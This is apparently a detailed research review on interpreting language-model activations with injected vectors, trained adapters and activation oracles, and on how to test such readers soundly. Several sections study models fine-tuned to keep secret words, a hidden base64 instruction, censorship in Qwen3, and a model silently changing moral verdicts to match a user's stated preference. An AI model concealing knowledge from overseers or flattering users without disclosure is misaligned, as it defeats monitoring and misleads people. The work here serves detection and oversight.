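A model given only the text sometimes does worse than one given descriptions of the vectors. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a reader whose training rewarded descriptions that let a second model rebuild the vector. One task was to identify which of nine native languages the writer of an English essay spoke. For almost all 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen3 8B was more accurate with descriptions of four to eight vectors than with the text itself.

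Qwen computes the vectors from the essays, which contain clues to the writer's native language. It apparently represents some of these clues without being able to report them when asked. Alternatively, the trained reader may have drawn part of the conclusion itself. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) argues that someone who has the transcript can gain from also reading vectors only on claims that the transcript leaves open, such as what the model is planning. The first explanation is compatible with that argument, because the argument concerns which information is present, not how easily a model can use it.

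### Thirty-two attempts at one answer

Li and colleagues kept the scoring rule from *Patchscopes*, which counts an answer as correct if injecting the vector at any layer produces it. On Llama, this gave untrained injection 32 attempts per vector, while the fine-tuned reader and the text-only model had one each.

If a single attempt is right with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, at least one of 32 is right with probability

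$$1 - (1-p)^{32}.$$

An answer that the model produces by luck 1% of the time will then count as correct in 28% of cases, and one that it produces by luck 5% of the time will count as correct in 81%. Outputs from neighbouring layers are often similar, so the real effect is smaller.

When Li and colleagues used only the layer-15 vector and injected it only at the first layer, accuracy on the six tasks fell to between 6% and 16%. Some of the drop may come from a poor pair of layers, since the 38% average covered source layers 1 to 15. A second comparison measures the effect of repeated attempts alone. On questions about invented people, untrained injection named the right favorite sport in 24% of cases and the right board game in 27%. An ordinary Llama with no vectors, sampled 32 times and scored by the same rule, reached 19% on both.

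The injection scores were also unstable. When Li and colleagues ran the same evaluation in sequence instead of in parallel on separate processors, the average on the six fact tasks rose from 38% to 49%. They attribute this to non-determinism, but 11 points seems a lot for run order alone to explain, so neither figure is very dependable. In the second run, injection reached 86% on athletes' sports, above the text-only model's 76%, but its average was still well below the text-only model's.

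### People who don't exist

A test can show that a fact came from the subject model only if the reader doesn't already know it. Li and colleagues therefore invented 72 people, each with a country and a favorite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They had other models write 500 biographies and interviews for each person, about 36,000 texts in all, and trained the subject model on them. The reader never saw these texts. Li and colleagues then took the subject model's vectors for the prompt "My name is", followed by a person's name, and asked the reader about that person.

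There are three versions of the dataset, PersonaQA:

- In the basic version, the facts suit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan, likes biryani and plays cricket.
- In the shuffled version, the names stay the same but the facts move between people, so Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing.
- In the fantasy version, everything is invented. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

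The fine-tuned reader named the right country 72% of the time with the basic version, but only 3% of the time with the shuffled version. The subject model had learned that Mohammad Aziz was French, but the reader's answers fitted the name instead. They matched the original, unshuffled countries 94% of the time. So the reader apparently recovered the name from the vector and guessed the country from the name.

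On the fantasy version, both the fine-tuned reader and untrained injection scored zero for all six attributes. Yet when asked in words, the subject model recalled 50 to 92% of the facts, depending on the attribute.

Li and colleagues then built a larger fantasy set, with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute, and trained the reader on part of it. They tested the reader in two situations. In the first, the subject model had also been trained on the invented world, and the test used people left out of the reader's training. In the second, the vectors came from an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on any of these people. The table gives the average over the six attributes, in percent.

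| Version | Who learned the invented facts | Untrained injection | Fine-tuned reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | subject | 23 | 33 |
| Shuffled | subject | 12 | 4 |
| Fantasy | subject | 0 | 0 |
| Larger fantasy set | both | 35 | 24 |
| Larger fantasy set | reader | 37 | 27 |

("Untrained injection" here means that nobody taught the reader to describe vectors. In the last two rows it had still learned the invented facts.)

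If the readings reflect the subject model's knowledge, the last row should be zero, but its scores are slightly higher than those in the row above. Guessing accounts for some of these scores, since a random choice among ten answers is right 10% of the time, and untrained injection again had 32 attempts. The reader may also have identified a name from the vector and supplied facts about that person from its own training. The two rows probably used different people, so the small difference between them means little.

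The zeros in the fantasy version are hard to interpret. A model can have learned that Gravos Brixuna likes Zephyrball without retrieving that fact when it processes "My name is Gravos Brixuna", because the prompt has nothing to do with sport. A faithful description then wouldn't mention Zephyrball either. Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on the larger set to test whether the vectors held the facts. It averaged only 25%, not far above guessing, so the vectors may have contained little information about them.

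The zeros therefore show that these readers can't be relied on to extract whatever the subject model knows, but they don't show that the readers misdescribe what a vector contains. Nor does every reader fail in this way. Karvonen and colleagues trained readers more broadly, and those readers recovered facts that fine-tuning had added only to the subject model.

### When the reader and the subject are the same model

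In basic self-interpretation, the reader has the same weights as the subject. It can't add a fact that the subject's weights don't contain, so the situation in the last row of the table can't arise. If the reader describes Mohammad Aziz as probably coming from Pakistan, the subject model would predict the same thing.

We can usually find out what facts a model has learned by asking it. Researchers inject a vector to learn what the model was representing at one moment, and knowledge the reader shares with the subject model makes this harder, because the reader can supply what the vector lacks. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model that represents several clues about a user but hasn't inferred that the user is Irish. A reader may combine the clues itself and report an inference that the subject model never made.

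The problem also arises when researchers look for hidden knowledge. The post *current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a test on Qwen3, a Chinese model that avoids certain political topics. The reader was a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3, so when the researchers asked it whether the subject was hiding information about Tiananmen Square or the detention of Uyghurs, it could answer from its own training. It revealed censored information even more readily when it was given no vectors. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuning had partly undone the model's censorship.

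One of Li and colleagues' experiments suggests how to separate the vector's contribution from the reader's prior knowledge. They gave a subject model trained on the shuffled facts a prompt that described a person without naming them, for example by country and favorite food, and ended with "Their name is". They then injected each vector from layers 20 to 31 into two readers, at the layer it came from.

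A reader with the same shuffled knowledge produced the full name in 15 to 19% of cases, but a reader that had learned the unshuffled facts never did, so the first result doesn't show that the vector held the full name. The second reader produced part of the name in 3% of cases at layer 20 and 14% at layer 31. Li and colleagues suggest that the subject was about to write the first name, so the vector already contained it, while the surname had to come from the reader's knowledge of the person.

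The same approach could answer questions about real facts. For example, to test whether a vector from "the performer of Imagine" already contains John Lennon's name, we could fine-tune a copy of the model on the false claim that someone else performed the song, then inject the original model's vector into both the original and the copy. If the copy still answers "John Lennon", the name probably came from the vector. If it names the other performer, the vector probably held only the song, and the reader supplied the performer from what it had learned. This suggestion is untested, and fine-tuning might also change how the copy processes the vector. Checking that the copy still reads unrelated names correctly would help rule that out.

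### What a sound test needs

Every test needs a run without the vector to measure how many answers the reader can guess. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) took vectors from 250 one-sentence patient summaries and asked three fine-tuned readers about them. The readers named the patient's sex correctly in 99 to 100% of cases, but a model with no information about the patient was right 70% of the time. For names, where guessing doesn't help, the readers were right in at most 9% of cases and invented a name in 87 to 99%.

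Zhao and colleagues also gave a model the original summaries, and it answered almost everything correctly. A reader has to score higher than a text-only run like this before anyone can claim that the reader revealed something the text doesn't. The comparison is fair only if both models get the same number of attempts and the same length limit. Researchers should choose the injection layer and scale on separate examples and keep them fixed.

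The wording of the question can also supply the answer. Li and colleagues asked their fine-tuned reader about the New Zealand coin and added that the official currency "must be" the shekel. The reader answered that it was the shekel. When they suggested the forint more tentatively, the reader answered no and gave the New Zealand dollar. A question like "Is the model hiding something about Tiananmen Square?" is also leading, so a test should include the same question about vectors for which the answer is no.

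The most informative control keeps the text the same and changes the model's internal state, so a reader that depends on the text will give the same answer each time. In *current activation oracles are hard to use*, the researchers gave Qwen3 32B pairs of problems, one complete and one with a necessary number missing. They took vectors from 54 neutral phrases that fitted both contexts, such as "That means we only need to". When asked whether information was missing, the reader gave the same answer for both contexts in 53 of the 54 cases. The vectors may not have encoded whether a number was missing, which a linear probe could have tested. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the later conference paper, recommends controls for text inversion and a run without vectors as standard checks.

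*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, with a reader trained to describe the original model's vectors. The experiment used three fine-tuned copies of that model, each of which had learned to hint at a different secret word without saying it. All three copies received the same text, and the reader, applied unchanged, produced a different answer for each. Neither text inversion nor the reader's own knowledge can explain the differences, since the text was the same and the reader had never learned which copy had which word.

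## Can a small learned correction make a frozen model a better reader?

Fine-tuning a reader can improve its descriptions, but the reader is then no longer the model under study. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) looked for a smaller change. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, they keep all of the model's weights frozen and train only $f$, the function applied to the vector on its way into the prompt. A trained function of this kind is an adapter. They compared several forms:

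- $f(h) = h$ leaves the vector unchanged.
- $f(h) = \alpha h$ multiplies it by one learned number.
- $f(h) = \alpha h + b$ also adds an offset $b$, a learned list of 4,096 numbers that is the same for every vector.
- $f(h) = \alpha h + UV^\top h + b$ has an extra low-rank part. $V^\top$ takes a small number of measurements of the vector, such as 64, and $U$ turns each measurement into a direction to add.
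- $f(h) = Wh + b$ uses a full matrix, which can turn any direction into any other.

The training data are pairs of a vector and a known label, such as an SAE feature and its auto-interp label. For each pair, the researchers scale the vector to length 1, inject $f(h)$ in place of a token embedding in the question "What is the meaning of X?", and compute the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p\big(y_t \mid I, f(h), y_{<t}\big),$$

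where $I$ is the interpretation prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the label. The loss is low when the model gives each token of the label a high probability. Training then adjusts $f$ to lower it. The model doesn't write anything during training, and its own weights never change. For Llama 3.1 8B, this takes four to six hours on one GPU.

### Most of the improvement comes from the offset

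The table shows the loss on vectors that the adapter didn't see in training. The SAE features come from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, and the topic vectors come from the "Tell me about [topic]" prompts.

| Form of $f(h)$ | Learned numbers | Loss, SAE features | Loss, topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h$ | 0 | 4.834 | 3.858 |
| $\alpha h$ | 1 | 4.543 | 3.523 |
| $\alpha h + b$ | 4,097 | 1.787 | 1.366 |
| $\alpha h + UV^\top h + b$ (rank 64) | 528,000 | 1.619 | 1.205 |
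| $UV^\top h + b$ (rank 64) | 528,000 | 1.646 | 1.247 |
| $Wh + b$ | 16.8 million | 1.743 | 1.160 |

A loss of 4.834 means that the model gave the label's tokens a typical probability of $e^{-4.834}$, or 0.8%. A scale and an offset raise this to 17%, and the best low-rank version raises it to 20%. The offset accounts for 2.76 of the total improvement of 3.22 on SAE features, or about 85%, and for 80% of the improvement on topics.

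These shares probably overstate how much the offset improves the content of a description. The loss counts every token equally, including stock phrases such as "references to" and the quotation mark that ends each label, so an offset that taught the model only the usual wording of the labels would still lower the loss a good deal. Testing the offset without the vector would show how much of the 85% comes from wording, but the comparison doesn't include that test.

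A better test of content is whether texts written to fit a description activate the feature. With the best of six scales, they did so 31.3% of the time for descriptions generated without training and 49.2% of the time for those generated with a learned scale and offset. The low-rank adapter scored 47.8%, despite its lower loss. So the adapter improves the content, but a lower loss doesn't guarantee a better description.

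### What the offset contains

To find out what the offset encodes, Pepper and colleagues rewrote all the labels for one set of SAE features in capital letters and trained a new adapter on them. They then used it to describe 1,000 other features at six scales. The scale multiplies only the vector, so the offset dominates at low scales.

| Scale | Descriptions in capitals | Texts that activated the feature |
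|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 12.6% |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 28.3% |
| 1.3 | 99.4% | 40.7% |
| 2.1 | 80.1% | 42.8% |
| 3.4 | 16.8% | 38.5% |
| 5.5 | 1.4% | 24.6% |

The capitals must come from the offset, because they disappear as the vector gets stronger. Good descriptions need a balance between the offset and the vector. For the event-handler feature, this adapter produced "EVENT HANDLING AND CALLBACKS IN PROGRAMMING" at scales 1.3 and 2.1, but a generic line about an assistant explaining a new concept at 0.5 and a definition of a preposition at 5.5.

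The offset also contains default content. If the injected vector is zero, only $b$ is left, and the model still writes a fluent answer. In this case, an adapter trained on SAE labels produced "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives", and one trained on Wikipedia topics produced "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin". A user who saw the second answer would have no reason to suspect that the injected vector was zero. It is therefore worth checking an adapter's zero-vector output first and distrusting descriptions that resemble it.

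The offset is the same for every vector, so it can't supply anything specific to one of them. Whatever the model gets right about a particular feature must come from $\alpha h$, which points in the same direction as the original vector. A frozen Llama can therefore already interpret many of these directions, but untrained injection fails because, without the offset, the model often doesn't use them to write the right kind of answer.

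The offset may act as an instruction to write descriptions like those in the training labels. It may also correct a mismatch by moving the injected vector closer to where token embeddings normally lie. Pepper and colleagues favour the first explanation because one adapter trained on features from all 32 layers did as well as 32 separate adapters. In a quick version of the feature test, the single adapter scored 65.7%, compared with 64.7% for the separate adapters and 41.0% without training. But all these vectors enter the model at the token embedding, so a single correction towards typical embeddings would also suit vectors from every layer. Testing the average token embedding as an untrained offset would help distinguish the two explanations.

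*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found a similar result when testing whether models notice injected concepts. It trained a single vector, added throughout processing, on 400 concepts and tested it on 100 others. Detection improved by 74.7% with no false alarms, but naming the concept improved by only 21.9%. The researchers think the vector mainly makes the model report more assertively and leaves the underlying mechanism unchanged.

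### Naming Wikipedia topics

The clearest success is on the Wikipedia topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 6 to 20 descriptions of each topic. Pepper and colleagues trained a full-matrix adapter on 44,673 topics and tested it on the other 4,964. A separate text-embedding model then compared each new description with entries for all roughly 50,000 topics. Recall at 1 is the share of new descriptions whose correct topic ranked first.

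The adapter's recall at 1 was 93.7% with the best of six scales, compared with 1.3% for the untrained model. Picking the best of six descriptions requires the answer key, which a user doesn't have. With one description at a fixed scale, the adapter still reached 82.9%.

With the adapter, the model can name a topic in words that the prompt doesn't use. After "Tell me about propagating gradients back through a neural network", four of its five descriptions mentioned backpropagation, and the fifth was about automatic differentiation, the broader family of methods. The prompt does state the topic, so the test shows that the model can read the vector but doesn't show that the vector reveals anything missing from the text.

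False details also don't lower the score. One description of a held-out topic was "Chuuk Lagoon, the site of the largest naval battle in history". Historians usually consider the Battle of Leyte Gulf, in the Philippines, to be the largest. The untrained model had described a small bay or inlet, which is vague but makes no false claim about history.

The same test on other models shows that an offset isn't always enough. The table gives recall at 1, in percent, using the best of six scales.

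| Model | Untrained | Scale and offset | Full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3 | 79.4 | 93.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | not reported | 46.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.02 | 8.3 | 52.6 |

Qwen can name most topics only if the adapter changes the directions themselves. Missing instructions therefore can't be the only reason untrained injection fails, at least in that model.

### Why a full matrix works for topics but not for features

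On SAE features, the full matrix reached a loss of 0.64 on its training data but 1.743 on new features, so it had largely memorised the labels. Stopping early didn't help, because after one pass through the data its loss on new features was already slightly higher than that of the low-rank version.

The number of labels doesn't explain the difference. Pepper and colleagues considered this explanation first, because each topic has about 17 descriptions and each feature only one label. But the loss on new topics kept falling even when they trained with a single label per topic, and the full matrix still overfitted when they gave each feature six labels.

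Their remaining explanation is that topic vectors occupy far fewer directions than SAE features. About 200 directions contain over 90% of the variation among topic vectors, whereas SAE features spread over nearly all 4,096. A matrix that acts mainly on 200 directions has about 820,000 effective parameters (200 × 4,096) instead of 16.8 million. With features, the matrix has enough freedom to work like a lookup table. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers didn't vary the number of directions while keeping everything else the same.

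The extra freedom also makes an adapter less useful for other kinds of vectors. The full matrix trained on topics scored 23.4% on SAE features, below the untrained model's 31.3%, while a scale and an offset trained on the same topics scored 41.1%. This is good evidence that the small adapter learned something general, since its training included no SAE features.

### Do larger models read themselves better?

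Larger models are better at most tasks, so a higher score alone wouldn't show that they are better at reading their own vectors. Pepper and colleagues therefore added a baseline named after the game Taboo, in which each model receives a topic in words and has to describe it without using its name. The same retrieval system scores these descriptions. They tested four Qwen 2.5 models, each with a full-matrix adapter trained on vectors from the middle half of its layers. The scores are recall at 100, the percentage of descriptions whose correct topic was among the hundred closest topics.

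| Model size | Trained adapter | Taboo baseline | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 74.4 | 93.4 | 19.0 |
| 14 billion | 77.2 | 97.6 | 20.4 |
| 32 billion | 81.4 | 97.6 | 16.2 |
| 72 billion | 84.8 | 97.7 | 13.0 |

The untrained models stayed below 2% at every size. Pepper and colleagues conclude that self-interpretation improves faster than general knowledge of the topics. The gap between self-interpretation and the Taboo baseline shrinks from 14 billion parameters upwards, but by then the baseline is so close to 100% that it has little room to rise. The baseline also isn't a true upper limit, because models playing Taboo aren't allowed to use the topic's name, which models reading a vector can use.

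Larger models often have longer vectors, which gives a full-matrix adapter more numbers to train. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models both have vectors of 5,120 numbers, so comparing them removes this difference. The larger model did better on average over the middle layers, but its best layer had a lower recall at 1 than the smaller model's best layer (32.3% against 39.9%).

### Finding a name the model never writes

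The tests so far use vectors that mostly represent one thing. Pepper and colleagues also tried ordinary activation vectors from two-step questions such as "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of". Llama 3.1 8B answers "Athens" without mentioning Plato. If a description of one of its vectors mentions Plato, the model may have identified the author before answering.

They sampled 500 questions that Llama answered correctly and for which it could also name the middle entity when asked. They had the model describe the vectors at every layer and about 20 positions, ten times each. With a scale-and-offset adapter trained on Wikipedia topics, the descriptions named the middle entity for 455 of the 500 prompts (91.0%), compared with 282 (56.4%) without a trained adapter. An adapter trained on SAE features reached only 332 (66.4%). A common failure with that adapter was naming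 the current token instead of a broader topic.

A prompt counts as a success if the name appears at least once in 32 × 20 × 10 = 6,400 descriptions, so lucky guesses inflate the success rate even more than they did with 32 attempts per vector. If the attempts were independent, one lucky guess per 10,000 descriptions would produce a success in 47% of prompts, and one per 2,500 would produce a success in 92%. The attempts aren't independent, so the real effect is smaller, but even very rare lucky guesses could account for a large part of a success rate measured this way.

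The rate per description is more informative. On the 280 prompts where both methods succeeded, the middle entity appeared in 4.26% of descriptions with the adapter and 0.38% without it. This works out to about 270 mentions per prompt instead of 24, far more than a chance rate of one in 2,500 would produce. These figures exclude the 175 prompts where only the adapter succeeded, and some of those successes may rest on a few mentions.

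The protocol Pepper and colleagues describe has no control for guessing. They could add one without generating new text, by searching each prompt's descriptions for the middle entity of a different prompt. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, warn that descriptions of early-layer vectors can overlap with the right names by accident, so they report their results with and without a filter for such overlaps.

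One worked example suggests that the descriptions are more than random guesses. The question is about the author of *Twenty Love Poems and a Song of Despair*, Pablo Neruda. With the adapter, none of the 1,920 descriptions from the six tokens up to and including "Twenty" mention Neruda. At the end of "Poems", nine out of ten do at layers 6 and 7. Without the adapter, the name never appears in more than three out of ten descriptions of any single vector.

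However, the reader may only be describing the book. The adapter was trained to produce encyclopedia-style descriptions, and such a description of *Twenty Love Poems* would naturally mention Neruda. Any mention of the name counts as a success, so the test can't distinguish a vector that represents Neruda from one that represents the book. The test could be repeated on vectors from a sentence such as "She left Twenty Love Poems and a Song of Despair on the train." If those descriptions mention Neruda just as often, the original readings are weak evidence of how the model answered the question.

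Even if the name really was read from the activation, that wouldn't show that the model used it. Biran and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer through shortcuts, such as guessing a popular name. Using untrained injection into LLaMA 3 8B, they then found the middle entity in 46% of cases, whether or not the model answered correctly. Pepper and colleagues tested only questions the model answered correctly, so their result can't show whether finding the name is linked to answering correctly.

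### Does a small adapter leave less room for invention?

Pepper and colleagues argue that a small adapter is safer than a fine-tuned reader because it has less capacity to learn false patterns. An adapter with 4,097 numbers can't store separate labels for tens of thousands of vectors, and it treats every direction the same way, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. Its success on unfamiliar kinds of vectors supports this.

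But the frozen model has billions of weights and can invent details by itself, as it did with Chuuk Lagoon. The offset can encourage this, since it makes the model answer confidently in a particular style whatever the vector holds. The argument also doesn't cover the full matrix behind the 93.7% result, which has 16.8 million learned numbers. So a small adapter rules out one source of error, but descriptions made with it still need the same checks as any others.

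Later work in 2026 mostly combines adapters with fine-tuning. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses an adapter with about 240 million parameters to turn one activation vector into a series of artificial token embeddings that a second model can read. With the second model frozen, an adapter trained to reproduce the source text improved answers only modestly, and a random adapter didn't help. Fine-tuning the second model without any vectors taught it the format of the tasks, but it still did poorly on facts about the source text unless it also had the trained adapter.

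In Pepper and colleagues' method, the offset apparently does some of the work that fine-tuning does there, by teaching the model what kind of answer to give. Meng and colleagues also use a matrix and an offset, to carry SAE features from smaller Gemma models into their fine-tuned 27-billion-parameter reader. They transfer only the change that a feature makes, so the offset cancels out:

$$A(h + v) - A(h) = Wv,$$

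where $A$ is the adapter and $v$ the feature. Their reader has already learned the task, so it doesn't need an offset to prompt the right kind of answer.

Zhao and colleagues confirm that untrained methods read vectors poorly. On questions about short texts, with vectors from Llama 3.1 8B, *SelfIE* scored 0.12 out of 1 and *Patchscopes* 0.03, while the trained methods scored between 0.42 and 0.62. None of these three papers tests a frozen reader with only a learned scale and offset. The evidence for that correction on models other than Llama comes from Pepper and colleagues themselves, and it is mixed. On SAE features from Gemma 2 9B, the correction raised the share of texts that activated the feature from 28.5% to 38.9%, but Qwen named only one topic in twelve with it.

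## What changes when the reader is fine-tuned to answer questions?

A learned offset mostly shows a frozen model what kind of answer to write. Fine-tuning changes the model's own weights, so the model can also learn to interpret vectors that it would otherwise misread. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, introduced this approach for open-ended questions. They use two copies of one model. The first is the subject model, whose weights stay fixed, and the second becomes the reader. A training example takes four steps:

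1. Put an instruction in front of an ordinary user message, for example an instruction to talk like a pirate.
2. Have a GPT model write a question about the instruction, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", together with the answer.
3. Run the subject model on the combined text and save activation vectors from part of it.
4. Inject the vectors into the reader's prompt along with the question, and adjust the reader's weights to make the right answer more probable.

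When the vectors come only from the user's message, none come from the instruction's tokens, so the reader has to detect the instruction through its effect on later positions.

Barez and colleagues note that this training addresses the main weakness of untrained injection, because the reader gets practice with the unfamiliar vectors. They are less sure how well the skill carries over to vectors unlike those in the training data.

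### A million examples

Karvonen and colleagues wanted a reader that could answer almost any question about a vector, and they call such a reader an activation oracle. They trained oracles on three kinds of data:

- **Questions about instructions.** These come from Pan and colleagues' dataset.
- **Yes-or-no questions about a text.** The researchers rewrote seven existing classification datasets as questions such as "Is this statement true?".
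- **Context prediction.** The oracle receives vectors from 1 to 20 neighbouring tokens and has to write the 1 to 20 tokens that came before or after them.

The full set has about a million examples, of which roughly 600,000 are context prediction. That task needs no labels, so any text can supply more examples.

Training takes relatively little computation because it uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each weight matrix unchanged and learns a small addition to it, in the same form as the low-rank part of Pepper and colleagues' adapter. Training an oracle took 10 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, for Qwen3 8B and 90 hours on the newer H200 for Llama 3.3 70B. However, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, using an oracle to answer one question takes more computation than producing the vector did, whereas running a linear probe takes almost none.

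More varied training data generally helped. Of four training mixtures compared on twelve combinations of model and test, the full mixture did best on ten. In a smaller comparison with 400,000 examples per mixture, a mixture with context prediction beat one without it on most tests, even though it contained fewer questions and answers.

### Models with something to hide

The most important tests used subject models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep a secret. The oracles had been trained only on vectors from the models before that fine-tuning.

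In one test, 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B played the game Taboo, each giving hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. The oracle had to name the secret word using vectors from a prompt that didn't contain it. It succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, which was based on the logit lens. In another test, Llama 3.3 70B followed an extra instruction written into its prompt in base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

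The Taboo result is better evidence than the base64 result that an oracle can read something beyond the text, because the secret word exists only in the subject model's weights, while the base64 instruction is in the prompt in encoded form. The oracle was also easier to use than the earlier methods, which needed up to four hand-tuned steps, although the researchers wrote two questions per task and kept the better one.

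A method that doesn't use activations still beat the oracle on the base64 task. It has the subject model continue a user's message that begins with words like "The secret is", and the continuation often reveals the secret.

Karvonen and colleagues also gave oracles the difference between a fine-tuned model's vector and the original model's vector for the same prompt. Some of the fine-tuned models had learned to give risky financial advice. The oracles' descriptions helped a second model identify the subject of the fine-tuning about as well as an existing method that needed tuning for each task.

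### Facts the reader never learned

Li and colleagues found that a fine-tuned reader given vectors for "Mohammad Aziz" guessed his country from his name. Karvonen and colleagues repeated this test with 100 invented people whose facts didn't match their names. On the three open models, accuracy was about 5% for untrained injection and 14% for the full oracle. The oracle's accuracy on Claude Haiku 3.5 was 35%, though the additional kinds of training data made no clear difference on that model.

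To get these scores, the oracles must have read some of the facts from the subject model's vectors. They had never learned the invented facts, and often only three to five of the 100 people shared an answer, so a guess would be right about 3 to 5% of the time. The scores therefore refute the claim that trained readers can only repeat what they have already learned.

Fine-tuning the reader doesn't make any particular answer trustworthy, since the oracles for open models were wrong six times out of seven. The subject models recalled over 80% of the facts when asked open questions but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so their vectors may have represented the facts only weakly, leaving the oracles less to find.

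### Vague answers and invented hens

The secret-keeping models are artificial, and fine-tuning a model on a single behaviour may leave unusually clear traces. *current activation oracles are hard to use* describes tests of the released Qwen3 oracles on an ordinary reasoning model, Qwen3 32B, as it worked through problems. Across 77 sets of vectors, a judging model rated 49.4% of the answers as vague or generic. A typical vague answer was that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which could apply to almost anyone doing mathematics.

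The more specific answers were often wrong. When Qwen was calculating the number of ways to arrange plates in a circle, the oracle's output described Qwen as considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". For a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, the output mentioned fish in a pond and eggs laid by two hens. These answers aren't entirely random, since both the plates and the letters involve counting arrangements, but they would mislead someone who didn't know the problem.

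### Text inversion

A correct answer can be misleading too. Suppose a model writes a sentence about modular arithmetic and then "Wait". We give the oracle the vector at "Wait" and ask what the model is uncertain about, and it answers "modular arithmetic". The oracle may have read the model's uncertainty from the vector. But attention also carries information about earlier words to that position, so the answer may instead come from text inversion, where the oracle recovers the phrase "modular arithmetic" from the vector and makes a sensible guess.

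Activation oracles are especially likely to answer by recovering nearby text, because context prediction trains them to reconstruct it. They can use the same shortcut on many of the questions about instructions. For example, an oracle can recover the words "talk like a pirate" and then describe the tone.

An answer obtained this way shows that the vector retained the words, but it doesn't show what the model did with them. The secret-word test rules out this shortcut because the word never appears in the text. For an ordinary model, researchers have to find questions that the nearby text doesn't answer, and the post describes three tests that use such questions.

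In the first, Qwen had to solve an arithmetic problem without writing any reasoning, and the oracle had to predict its answer. For problems whose answers were −8369, 909, 2408 and 138, the oracle output "the number 10" every time. A differently worded question produced "12" for two of them and "123456789" for a third. The oracle gave the same numbers even for 1 + 1. The right number may have ranked high among its possible answers, but the researchers didn't check.

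The second test used moral dilemmas in which Qwen changed its verdict to match a preference stated by the user, without mentioning the user in its reasoning. The oracle had to distinguish ten such cases from ten without a stated preference. The score for this kind of test is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(s_{+} > s_{-}).$$

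The oracle scored 0.60 at best, where guessing would score 0.5. A probe scored 0.77, though that is probably too high because the researchers tested it on its own training data.

In the third test, which used complete and incomplete problems, the oracle gave the same verdict for 53 of 54 pairs with identical tokens. When Qwen worked on the incomplete problems in its own words, the oracle reported missing information 78% of the time. When the researchers replaced those words with the neutral phrases from the complete problems, the rate fell to 57%, close to the 59% for the complete problems. So the verdict depended on the wording, even though Qwen was still working on a problem it couldn't solve. The oracle also never identified which information was missing.

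Results were more mixed when the oracle was asked why Qwen changed its mind. It gave a correct and specific reason for about 10% of 2,300 changes of mind, or 5% after the researchers removed cases that a model could answer from the preceding text. They then edited the reasoning in 15 cases so that Qwen would change its mind for a different reason, but left the tokens the oracle received unchanged. The oracle's answer changed correctly in eight cases, and each of those answers repeated a word from just before those tokens.

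### Where the oracles did show signal

The clearest success involved activation steering. When the researchers added a weak "pirate" direction to Qwen's activations, its reply about its day barely changed. A language model that read the reply did not detect the change, but the oracle described "the mysteries of the sea" and an adventurous mood. Text inversion can't explain this, since the text contained nothing about pirates. The steering result may help explain the good results on secret-keeping models, if fine-tuning similarly shifts all their vectors in one direction.

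Oracles also predicted neighbouring tokens, a task close to the one they were trained on, better than a language model that received the same tokens as text. The advantage was larger for preceding tokens (a score of 0.45 against 0.20). The oracle also did better at choosing among four possible reasons for a change of mind, with 66% correct against 47% for the text-only model. But there were only 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers.

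### Better questions for training

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) suspected that the training questions were partly to blame. Many questions in Pan and colleagues' dataset ask about details of a complicated instruction, and the vector may not contain those details. An oracle trained on such questions learns to guess, or to give answers too vague to be wrong.

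In the replacement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a piece of the subject model's reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The oracle receives vectors only from the first part. The question must be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the subject model's state at that point. The researchers also took the context-prediction examples from the subject model's own reasoning, gave the oracle vectors from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and doubled the injection strength.

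The researchers built AObench to measure the effect. Its eleven tests include secret words, hidden numbers and identical tokens from different contexts. After adjustment for guessing, the average score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. Replacing the questions alone raised it to 0.310, the largest gain from any single change. Answers became more specific, and the oracle improved noticeably on the test with identical tokens, which is the best available check for text inversion. The researchers still describe the capability gains as marginal and say that their oracles often hallucinate. Oracles trained for narrow tasks consistently matched linear probes but never clearly beat them.

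They also think the earlier results on moral dilemmas were too pessimistic. Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question, so their written answers look like guesses even when they give "Yes" a higher probability in cases where it is correct. On a similar task, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time but had an AUC of 0.83. This bias can't fully explain the earlier results, because the earlier post already reported AUCs of 0.55 to 0.60. However, an AUC calculated from written answers instead of probabilities would have the same problem, and ten cases of each kind are too few for a precise estimate.

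### Can an oracle tell when it is right?

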